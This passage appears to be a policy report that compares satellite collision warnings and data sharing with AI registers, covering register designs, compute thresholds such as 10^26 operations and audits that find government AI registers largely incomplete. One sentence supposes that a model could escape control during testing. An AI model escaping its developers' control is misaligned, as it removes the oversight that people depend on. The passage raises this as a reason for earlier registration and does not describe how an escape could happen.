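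### The American civil system

TraCSS, the US civil system, had 94 pilot organisations in December 2026, up from 17 in February. The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) puts their combined fleets at over 15,635 satellites. That is about 90% of the active satellites in the US catalogue. Starlink accounts for most of them, and without it the share is roughly 70%. These figures count registered users' fleets, and some of those users may not supply full details of their planned manoeuvres.

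Fourteen governments also have accounts, including those of Britain, Germany, Brazil and South Korea, but China and Russia do not. An account lets a government see the forecasts and warnings for satellites connected to it through a company's headquarters, a licence or the UN register. The UN register therefore helps establish which government should see a warning.

TraCSS has gained users, but its funding has not been secure. It grew out of a 2018 directive from President Trump, and an initial version began sending warnings to test users in September 2024. The following year, the second Trump administration proposed to end its funding and cut the Office of Space Commerce's budget to $10 million, from $65 million in 2024, according to Payload. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the administration's argument that private companies could provide the service "using the releasable portion of the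 DOD catalog". Those companies would still depend on the government's list. Industry groups replied that they needed TraCSS to support the new commercial services, according to The Space Review.

Congressional appropriators worked to reverse the 2026 cuts, but the administration asked for only $11 million for the office in 2027, according to isstracker.pl's *Commerce Department budget proposal revives concerns about TraCSS*. Taylor Jordan, the office's director, told lawmakers that work on TraCSS would continue under the 2027 request, although FedScoop notes that the request did not mention the system. The office planned to release the full system in 2026, but in December it still described the system's users as pilot users.

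For now, TraCSS runs alongside the military's warning service. The military intends to eventually stop routinely providing the services TraCSS offers, but it will keep maintaining the authoritative catalogue. Cancelling TraCSS would therefore leave the catalogue in place but put the plan for a civilian warning service in doubt.

### China, Russia and the close approaches of 2025 and 2026

Chinese and Russian operators share much less information than most of their Western counterparts. At a conference in Turkey in October 2026, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice president in charge of Starlink, showed a chart of organisations that withhold their satellites' predicted paths. Chinese and Russian bodies featured prominently, but the chart also included some from the United States, Europe and Japan (Sayers, 2026, *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*).

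In six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches (some 900 a day) within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. It also said that Starlink encountered 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared their flight paths. SpaceX has an interest in persuading others to join its platform, and a close approach is not necessarily dangerous. Still, the figures suggest that unshared plans are a routine problem.

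One close approach in December 2025 shows how little time there can be for a warning. A Chinese Kinetica-1 rocket released nine satellites on 10 December, and less than 48 hours later one of them passed about 200 m from Starlink 6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Nicolls said that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of existing satellites, according to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that it used a ground-based tracking system to choose its launch times, according to Behind the Black's *China launches recoverable capsule* (2025). It added that two days after launch was beyond the period such checks usually cover.

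Both statements can be true, since a launch company may check the ascent properly while nobody is responsible for checking the next two days. In Jonathan's Space Report, McDowell wrote that US tracking data came too late for SpaceX to make an avoidance manoeuvre, even though the Space Force had catalogued the launch faster than usual. He was not sure which of the nine satellites was involved but thought it might belong to the United Arab Emirates. If the owners had published their planned orbits, SpaceX would not have had to wait for the tracking data.

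Cooperation with China is possible when both sides want to avoid a collision. In October 2025 NASA and China coordinated to prevent one for the first time, according to Sayers, though neither shared more than it had to. China may soon have a stronger reason to cooperate, because Chinese companies plan large fleets of their own. One, SpaceSail, intends to launch more than 10,000 satellites.

The Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 posed a different kind of problem on 17 October 2026, when it manoeuvred close to ICEYE-X36, an American-registered radar satellite with links to Ukraine's war effort. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) estimates that it came within a few hundred metres without the owner's consent. Slashdot's *Russian Satellite's Close Shadowing of Radar Imaging Satellite Is a Big Deal* (2026)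 gives another estimate of about 26 m. An expert quoted in Wall's *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (2026) thought Russia was demonstrating its military prowess.

Better warnings might have helped ICEYE respond, but Russia did not make this approach out of ignorance, since it must have known the orbit of ICEYE's satellite well to fly so near it. An operator with a hostile neighbour therefore has a reason to withhold its exact plans, even though this makes accidental collisions more likely.

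### Why operators contribute

Operators share data mainly because they get warnings about their own satellites in return. An operator that submits an accurate forecast of where its satellites will be gets a better estimate of its own risk and helps others avoid them. Even competitors can benefit, since a collision can destroy their satellites and scatter debris through orbits they use.

According to Starlink, operators that submit their predicted paths to SpaceX's platform receive free collision warnings in return, based on Stargaze observations and other members' data. Starlink says it hopes to "motivate operators to take similar steps". SpaceX benefits too, because it owns more than 60% of active satellites and has more to lose from a crowded orbit than anyone else.

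Joining becomes more valuable as more operators join. If half of all operators share their plans and close approaches are spread evenly among them, both sides' plans are available for a quarter of the approaches between different operators' satellites. If 90% share, the figure is 81%. This could make a data-sharing scheme hard to start, because the first member would have nobody to exchange data with. Independent observations solve that problem, since even the first member gets warnings about objects that sensors have detected. An AI register without an equivalent source of information would need something else to offer its first members.

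Governments make similar exchanges. The US military has agreed to give SpaceX data from its high-accuracy catalogue in return for Stargaze observations, according to EconoTimes, which cites reporting by Breaking Defense. Some in the industry worry that the agreement will put rival tracking companies at a disadvantage, though they had no evidence that it had changed SpaceX's products. Jordan has mentioned data contributions as a possible alternative to user fees for TraCSS, according to isstracker.pl's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*.

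Free public warnings give operators less reason to share information, because they can receive the warnings without contributing anything. Limiting warnings to operators that share would encourage sharing but could leave some satellites without warnings, and debris from a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. A sensible compromise is to give every operator urgent warnings and reserve faster or more detailed screening for those that share their plans.

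Sensors can also make up for some missing declarations. The data LeoLabs supplies to TraCSS include detections of manoeuvres, according to SatNews. But a radar can detect a manoeuvre only after it has begun, while the owner could have announced it days earlier.

### The objection that nobody can enforce the rules

No international body can order a satellite to move, so an operator can ignore a warning because it wants to save fuel, distrusts the data, or expects the other satellite to move. Two operators may each wait for the other until it is too late. This is a serious objection, and it will become more serious as more companies run large fleets with automatic avoidance systems that may follow different rules.

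But the problem in most of the cases above was missing information rather than a lack of authority. Iridium would presumably have moved its satellite in 2009 if it had received a convincing warning. In 2021 nobody seems to have known there was anything to avoid, and in December 2025 the tracking data arrived too late. An authority could have helped by requiring operators to publish their plans, but an order to move would have depended on the same missing information. The Russian approach is the clearest case for enforcement, though Russia might well have ignored an order.

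Voluntary avoidance works best when an operator's own satellite is in danger, as Starlink's 355,000 manoeuvres show. It is less reliable when the harm would fall mostly on others. For example, an operator may have little reason to use fuel to remove an old satellite from a crowded orbit.

National governments can impose duties that no international body can. The US Federal Communications Commission requires geostationary satellites launched after 18 March 2002 to move to a disposal orbit at the end of their lives, and France has had a disposal law since 2010. Governments could make sharing orbital data a licence condition in the same way. Such rules would cover the companies each government licenses, but a government could easily exempt its own military satellites.

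## What an AI register would list

Each satellite is one object in one orbit, so it is easy to decide what the catalogue should count. This is harder for an AI register, because the same model can be inside hundreds of products and run as thousands of agents at once. A model is also a large file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Lawmakers have to decide whether to list models, copies, products or agents, and at what size or risk the duty to register begins.

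### One model, many counts

Suppose a company trains a model, releases it in January and releases an improved version in June. It sells access through an online interface, and 400 other firms build products on the model. It also publishes the weights of the June version, which outsiders download 3,000 times. Sixty of these outsiders fine-tune their copies (train them a little further on their own data) and publish the results. On a typical afternoon, 50,000 agents are running on one version or another.

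| What gets an entry | Entries | Who could supply the number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | The developer |
| Published version | 62 | The developer and the 60 outsiders |
| Product | At least 400 | The firms that built them |
| Installed copy | Perhaps 3,000 | Nobody |
| Running agent | 50,000 | Each operator, for its own agents |

Nobody can count the installed copies because some people delete the file and others pass it on. The number in the last row changes by the minute. If agents run for 20 minutes on average, 3.6 million of them start and finish in a day, about 50 times the number of objects the US military has catalogued since Sputnik.

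A single name can cover many AI models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Model Registries* that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI first described it. The largest was about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and OpenAI released only some of them to the public. By 2024, at least fifty models could have been called GPT-3.

When a rocket stage explodes, satellite analysts try to give every trackable fragment its own number, because each one can hit something independently. The same reasoning calls for different entries for AI, depending on the danger. A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy, so a regulator warning people about it needs an entry for the version and a list of who runs it. If a single agent is emptying someone's bank account, the regulator needs to know which operator can stop that agent, and an entry for the model is not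 much help.

### When a changed model needs a new entry

Developers alter their models constantly, so a register of models also needs a rule for when an altered model counts as a new one. McKernon and colleagues borrow theirs from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company list several strengths of one medicine as a single product. A developer could likewise register a family of similar models and give full details only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name.

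Read literally, the rule would allow a model to double in size through four successive increases of 19% without ever requiring a full entry. Comparing each version with the last one fully described would fix this. The proposal already limits the problem by requiring any model released more than two years after the family's first registration to start a new family.

The European Commission set a much higher threshold in guidelines it issued in July 2025. A firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of a new one only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, so the sixty modified copies in the example would probably not count as new models.

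New York leaves companies much of the decision about when a modified model needs a new disclosure. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes its own criteria, so two companies could make identical changes and report different numbers of models.

### The main designs

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was the first detailed American proposal. *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote with three others, develops the idea at length. Governments have meanwhile built their own lists, most of which register something other than models.

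| Design | What gets an entry | What triggers it | Who can read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Model | Size and capability near or just above GPT-4 | Government | Smaller models |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Model family and version | Any of several size or risk tests | Mainly government | Models not released to the public |
| EU high-risk database | AI system, and its use by public bodies | Use in a listed area, such as hiring | Public, with a closed part | Military and national security |
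| EU list of models with systemic risk | Model | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Public | Models below the line, unless designated |
| China's filings | Algorithm or service | Ability to influence public opinion | Public list of basic details | Services not offered to the public |
| US federal inventories | Use by an agency | Any AI use in scope | Public, with some omissions | Defense Department, intelligence agencies |
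| New York | Developer | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Public list, without contacts | Government bodies, academic research |
| Agent identifiers | Running agent | Dealings with outsiders | Whoever deals with the agent | Agents whose operators do not take part |

Operations here are the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. Policymakers use the total as a rough measure of how capable the model is likely to be.

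### Registers of models

Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, how they had trained it and its known capabilities. The weights and training data would stay with the company. Penalties for deceiving the government would include removal from the register, and the law would ban anyone from deploying or using an unregistered model. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, so the government would not have to find every offender itself.

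They also argued that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve a closer look. That works only if someone notices which developers haven't registered.

McKernon and colleagues ask for more: the model's architecture, the hardware, the security around the weights, the results of safety tests and the monitoring after release. Their register would not require developers to get a licence or meet a safety standard, because they judged the testing of AI models too immature in 2024 for governments to enforce either with confidence. Developers would check their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought this a fair compromise between the quarterly reports the US Commerce Department was then proposing and annual reports, which would soon be out of date.

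The proposal's most consequential choice is to require registration only when a developer is about to give the public access to a model. It acknowledges that a model can do harm earlier, if it escapes control during testing or somebody steals the weights, and that American regulators require nuclear plants to register from the design stage and new drugs before clinical trials. It still opts for public release because earlier entries would be less accurate and would cover many experimental models that are never released. As a result, models used only internally stay off the list, and a company could use its most powerful model in its own research for a year without declaring it.

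### Registers of uses and services

The EU database covers AI systems in areas where mistakes can seriously harm people, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the company that supplies such a system must register it before putting it on the market. Public bodies that use one must register too, but private users don't have to. A hiring tool that 500 companies use is therefore one entry, and the database does not show where it is running.

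Besides contact details, suppliers must state the system's purpose and briefly explain what data it uses and how it works, so McKernon and colleagues slightly understate the database's contents when they describe it as mainly a contact directory. Article 71 makes most of this public. Entries for biometrics, policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and systems for critical infrastructure go on national lists.

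A supplier can also decide that its system does not pose a high risk even though it falls in one of the listed areas. The 2024 text requires the supplier to register that decision, which is useful because it records the cases in which a company has excused itself from the main rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. The package would also postpone the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

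China began by registering algorithms. Rules announced in 2021 require companies to file, within ten days of launch, any algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. McKernon and colleagues report that a filing includes the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. In 2023 the government added a second procedure, with a security review, for generative AI services. A firm that only builds an app on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local registration, so the Chinese system counts models and products separately. The 2023 rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so this list also excludes internal deployment.

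US federal agencies list their own uses of AI every year. Each entry covers one use case, meaning one purpose in one agency. If ten agencies used the same model to summarise letters, the inventories would contain at least ten entries for it, but they would contain none for a powerful model that no agency used. Citizens can use them to see where the government relies on AI, but the inventories were never meant to show which AI systems exist.

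### New York's register of developers

New York's register, the newest of these, lists companies. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and to renew the filing every two years or when something important changes. The filing has no field for models. The state will publish the list of companies without the contacts. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened and companies have until 1 January 2027 to file.

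A register of companies avoids most of the counting problem, since a company has a legal identity and changes slowly. It also covers internal deployment better than the other designs do. A large developer needs a current filing to "develop, deploy, or operate" one of these models in the state, even if no outsider uses it. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

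Before releasing a large model, a developer must also publish a report with the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The public could compile a partial list of models from these reports, but it would omit models that developers keep inside the company.

The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company on the list, although the state can also recover the fees an unregistered company would have owed. Registered developers share the cost of running the scheme, so each has an incentive to get its rivals on the list because it then pays less.

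### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system behind it. A bank could then identify which agent is trying to open an account, which it could not do with a register of companies or models. They compare this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to facts about other 747s.

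Someone dealing with an agent could then look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. The operator could issue the identifiers and hold the records, so nobody would have to keep a central list of millions of agents. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an agent can have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people. Banks and websites could refuse agents without identifiers, which would give operators a reason to issue them. This incentive would not apply to agents that work entirely inside their operator's own computers.

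### Exemptions for governments

Nearly all these designs leave out the most secretive users. The EU Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to produce the inventories that other agencies do. New York's rules apply to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. A company that builds a model for the Pentagon may therefore still have to register, but New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

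The UN register of satellites is stricter here because the Registration Convention has no military exemption. States register most of their spy satellites, however vague the descriptions. An AI register that exempts military systems altogether would not contain even a vague entry for them, so outsiders could not tell a government with ten such systems from one with none.

### The 10^26 threshold

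President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI brought the figure of 10^26 operations into American policy by requiring developers to notify the government of models trained with more than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the figure. McKernon and colleagues also chose it, because they wanted a threshold just above every existing model so that the register would start with the next generation. The largest training run they cited, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had used an estimated 10^25 operations.

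A cut-off based on training compute assumes that more capable models need more computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, and a register with a 10^26 cut-off would omit them.

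Counting training differently would still leave them out. New York counts the original run plus fine-tuning and other later training towards the total. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that its figure already includes this later training.

The effect on New York's list is smaller, because a developer has to register if even one of its models is above the line. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most Claude models and that the largest could still exceed 10^26, in which case Anthropic has to register. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to notify the state of serious incidents apply only to models above the line. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold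 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

McKernon and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by adding other tests. A model would also qualify if it used 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a short piece of text) or had 10^12 active parameters, the weights it uses for each token. The three measures are related, because the computing power for the main training run is roughly

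*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 10^12 active parameters and 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so it would miss the computing test but meet the one for size.

The extra tests may still have missed the Claude models. Nesov's revised guess for one group of them is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, or 2.7 × 10^13 tokens in total. That implies about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below all three thresholds. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov's earlier one was 3 × 10^26 operations. The proposal also has a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models shown to make cyberattacks or the building of certain weapons easier. That could have caught the Claude models, but someone would have had to test them for those capabilities first.

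### How this differs from the 10 cm limit

The satellite catalogue's size limit of about 10 cm came from its sensors and priorities, and lowering it took new radars. By contrast, lawmakers could lower a computing threshold for an AI register by amending a statute.

The AI threshold is also worse because its meaning changes over time. A 10 cm fragment of a given mass and speed does the same damage today as it did in 1990, so the size limit has always meant roughly the same thing. A training run of 10^26 operations produces a more capable model each year, because developers find better methods. Suppose these methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year. In a little over two years, developers could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with fewer than 10^25, and the threshold would miss the new model even though it was just as dangerous.

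Unlike debris, developers can also respond to the threshold. A company that would rather not file can stop training just below it, at 9 × 10^25 operations. Usually only the developer knows the total, because laboratories keep it secret for competitive reasons. Nesov follows these models closely, yet Nesov's estimate still seems to have been several times too high, so a regulator working from public information could easily list the wrong models.

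### The case for a high threshold

A lower threshold has drawbacks, which are being debated in Washington. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which Sacks said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the objection that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November Sacks added that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and so favour rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's estimate that the threshold was a hundred times below the 10^27 operations of the leading models.

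Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakened that comparison, since several leading models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The worry about small firms can be tested against a rough training cost. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A company that can spend $14 million on one training run can presumably afford to fill in a form, though the bill may require much more than that. Sacks's argument is stronger where he says "eventually", because chips keep getting cheaper. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more companies each year, even as the most dangerous models become easier to train below it.

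A revenue test can protect the smaller firms without raising the computing threshold. New York already has one. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations does not have to register if its revenue is $500 million or less, though it still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. The weakness is that revenue does not measure what a model can do, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and stay off the list.

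Officials might also collect more than they can use. McKernon and colleagues did not want to "bloat the registry with thousands of low-risk AI models", and a small office could miss an important filing among thousands of trivial ones. But a declared entry takes little work to keep, whereas a piece of debris has to be tracked by radar repeatedly for as long as it stays in orbit. A name, a version and a contact would be enough for most models, and officials could ask for more when they had a reason.

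Anthropic itself has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. That makes the recommendation look less self-serving than Sacks suggests, although a large company can still afford the cost more easily than a small one.

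McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do, and McKernon and colleagues expected capability tests to supplement or replace size thresholds once the tests were good enough. A capability threshold would not go out of date as training methods improve. But although a developer can estimate computing power before training begins, it has to wait until there is a model before it can test capability, so a register that relied on capability alone could not list a dangerous model until the developer already had it.

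## How complete AI registers have been

A sensible threshold achieves little if the operators above it do not register. Auditors have found large gaps in most of the AI registers they have examined. In 2024, for example, the Dutch government's public register listed only 5% of the AI systems that government organisations reported to auditors.

Nearly all the evidence concerns governments' lists of their own AI. The registers of powerful private models are mostly too new to test.

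Tests of whether AI registers are complete are weaker than NORAD's tests of the satellite catalogue, which used a radar that detected objects whether or not they were listed. An AI auditor usually has to ask the operators again, so a system that an operator has forgotten or wants to hide may be missing from both the register and the audit.

### The Dutch count of 2024

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they were using and any they had experimented with in the previous five years. It chose organisations whose work affects citizens and businesses, such as the police and the tax authority. All 70 replied, reporting 433 systems in total. According to the full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), 22 of these were in the public register. The English summary, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024),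 gives the share as 5%.

Few people would expect to find many of the 433 systems in a register, since 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. Only 120 were in use, and five were of unknown status. Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered only 18% of the 120.

Registration was not yet compulsory either. Government policy was to list every AI system with a significant impact by the end of 2025, and the EU AI Act was due to require entries for high-risk systems in 2026. The 5% therefore shows how little the public could learn from the register, rather than how many organisations had broken a rule. But the organisations rated 30 of their current systems and experiments as high-risk, and the register had only 22 entries, so at least eight of these were missing.

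The Court asked organisations to fill in blanks but did not check whether their answers were correct or complete. It also excluded military and national security systems, and AI that officials used on their own initiative, such as ChatGPT on a personal account. The true number of systems was probably higher than 433, which would make the register's coverage even lower.

That December, Open State (2024), a Dutch foundation that campaigns for open government, reported that after two years the register contained only 2% of the government algorithms thought to have a significant impact, an even lower figure than the Court's. This figure is less certain because the total was an estimate, not a list of known systems. It also covers algorithms in general, including simple rule-based software that the Court did not count as AI.

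Coverage has since improved in some places, partly because ministries have looked for algorithms to register. The economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025) reported that its enterprise agency had published four algorithms before a task force identified 38. By August 2025 the agency had published 13, about a third of that number. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported in June 2025 that the tax authority had published 35 of its 84 "impactful" algorithms and that customs had published all 48 of its algorithms.

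These organisations counted their own algorithms, and their results don't give a new total for the whole government. The register was still incomplete in October 2026, according to *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on the local government news site Gemeente.nu. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that studied the ten largest municipalities using the register, wants registration to be compulsory. In 2025 the government thought it was too early for a legal duty.

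### New York State's missing tools

Outsiders can sometimes find AI systems without asking the operator. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou (2026) checked New York State's first inventory of its own AI against contract records and already publicized programs. Only 13 of about 100 state agencies had reported anything, and they listed 19 programs in total.

Several well-known programs were missing from the inventory. The motor vehicles department listed two AI tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Contract records showed that the State Police and the homeland security department both used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but only homeland security listed it. At least seven county social services departments had chatbots that were not listed.

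Of these checks, Zou's is the most like NORAD's radar tests, because it did not depend on what agencies chose to declare. It does not give a coverage figure, though, because Zou reported prominent examples and did not try to list all of the state's AI.

Agencies may have declared some of the missing programs to the state. They can ask it to withhold a tool from the public list for privacy or safety reasons. The state has not revealed how many tools it withheld. Dru Rai, the head of the state's IT office, guessed that withholding was why the list was "smaller than it should be", but was not sure. The state could publish the number of withheld entries without describing them, much as the US satellite catalogue lists restricted objects without their orbits.

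### Audits that only check what agencies declared

Many audits assess the entries in a register without looking for missing ones. In 2023 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies. Five agencies gave full information about every use they listed, and the other 15 left gaps or made mistakes. Thirteen omitted required details, such as a contact or the office responsible, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. But GAO could not use the agencies' own lists to find uses missing from them.

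The federal inventories seem to have become more useful since then. In July 2025 GAO used the inventories of 11 agencies as evidence in a report on generative AI. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told Zou that the federal criteria were more robust than New York State's. Federal agencies must determine whether a use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and uses with larger effects go through extra review.

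By the end of 2025, British government departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's website. The government had published 125 records by the time of writing. The register could still be incomplete, because the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and covered only the tools that departments had identified, however many they had overlooked.

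New York City's yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use is hard to interpret for the same reason. In March 2026, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) announced that a record number of agencies had disclosed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more of their tools, using more AI, or both. State auditors revisited the city's AI policies that August, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit.

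A published entry can also be of little use. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, a study by the research centre ADM+S found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information (*Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers, including private companies, that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary on their websites. The law does not create a central register, so anyone who wants a list has to search the employers' websites.

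*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 of them, or about 5%. Only 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the hiring tool.

The absence of an audit does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer could therefore decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters' opinions carry slightly more weight than the software's score, and an outsider has almost no way to check this.

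In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer department had examined bias audits from 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same documents. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison is good evidence that the city reviewed published audits poorly, but it does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

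The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because the department depends mainly on complaints and 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached it. It agreed to handle complaints better but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

The table collects the main results. The two complete results, from Dutch customs and the British departments, both compare a list with the operators' own inventories, so neither would reveal a tool the operators had overlooked.

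| List | Compared with | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register, central government AI | Systems reported to auditors | 2024 | 22 of 433 (5%) |
| Dutch register, impactful algorithms | Estimated total | December 2024 | 2% |
| Dutch register, tax authority | The authority's own inventory | June 2025 | 35 of 84 (42%) |
| Dutch register, customs | Customs' own inventory | June 2025 | 48 of 48 (100%) |
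| Dutch register, enterprise agency | A task force's inventory | August 2025 | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| British records, departments only | Tools the departments had identified | End of 2025 | 100% |
| Bias audits in New York City | Employers that students checked | 2024 | 18 of 391 (5%), not all covered by the law |

### Why systems are missing

Many omissions result from the registers' own rules. New York State's inventory, for example, excludes internal and back-office tools. A rule can also exclude more than its drafters probably intended. The state's criminal justice agency pays for police technology such as AI-powered licence plate readers, but the agency does not appear in the inventory. The state's IT office decided that none of the agency's own products counted as AI, and the agency does not track the AI that its grants pay for.

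Operators often decide for themselves whether a system is covered, and they have a reason to decide that it isn't. The EU AI Act imposes strict duties for high-risk systems but none for minimal-risk ones, and the Dutch auditors warned that this could encourage organisations to understate their systems' risk. Of the 287 systems they were using or testing, the organisations rated 155 as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. They could not say how to classify another 42.

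Three of the organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and each put it in a different risk category. Algemene Rekenkamer notes that they may have used it for different purposes, which can legitimately change the category. The auditors found some inconsistency and a motive for underrating risk, but did not prove that anyone had done so deliberately.

An operator's judgement can also leave a register empty. California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, although several of their programs had caused public controversy. Vague rules make such reports hard to challenge. Langevin argues that an agency may see software that ranks grant applications or helps sort child welfare cases as an internal tool, even though its results clearly affect the public.

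Some operators do not know that they are using AI. A satellite's owner knows that it has launched one, but an office can buy ordinary software without realising that it contains AI, or a supplier can add AI in an update. Of the 287 Dutch systems in use or on trial, organisations had bought 83 (29%) from outside. One organisation told the auditors there was a real chance that it could bring in AI without knowing. In 2026, Gemeente.nu described bought-in algorithms as a blind spot.

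Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, interviewed Dutch public bodies about software that selects people or cases for closer checks. NPD, the network of public bodies that commissioned the study, said in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026) that some bodies were still working out which of these tools they used, and some struggled to decide what counted as one. The interviews were not a representative sample, so they don't show how common the problem is.

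Contractors make it harder to keep a register complete. New York State's family services office was missing from the inventory even though it had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. The duty to report should have covered contractors, but the office may not have realised this.

Other entries are merely late. The Dutch finance ministry planned to register the algorithms of the tax authority and customs in 2025, but those of the benefits agency only in 2026. Onondaga County in New York skipped the state's first inventory and said it would join the next one. Delay probably matters more for AI than for satellites, because many AI systems are short-lived. If an entry takes two years to appear, the system may be gone by then. Of the 433 Dutch systems, 141 had ended by the time of the count, and the survey went back only five years.

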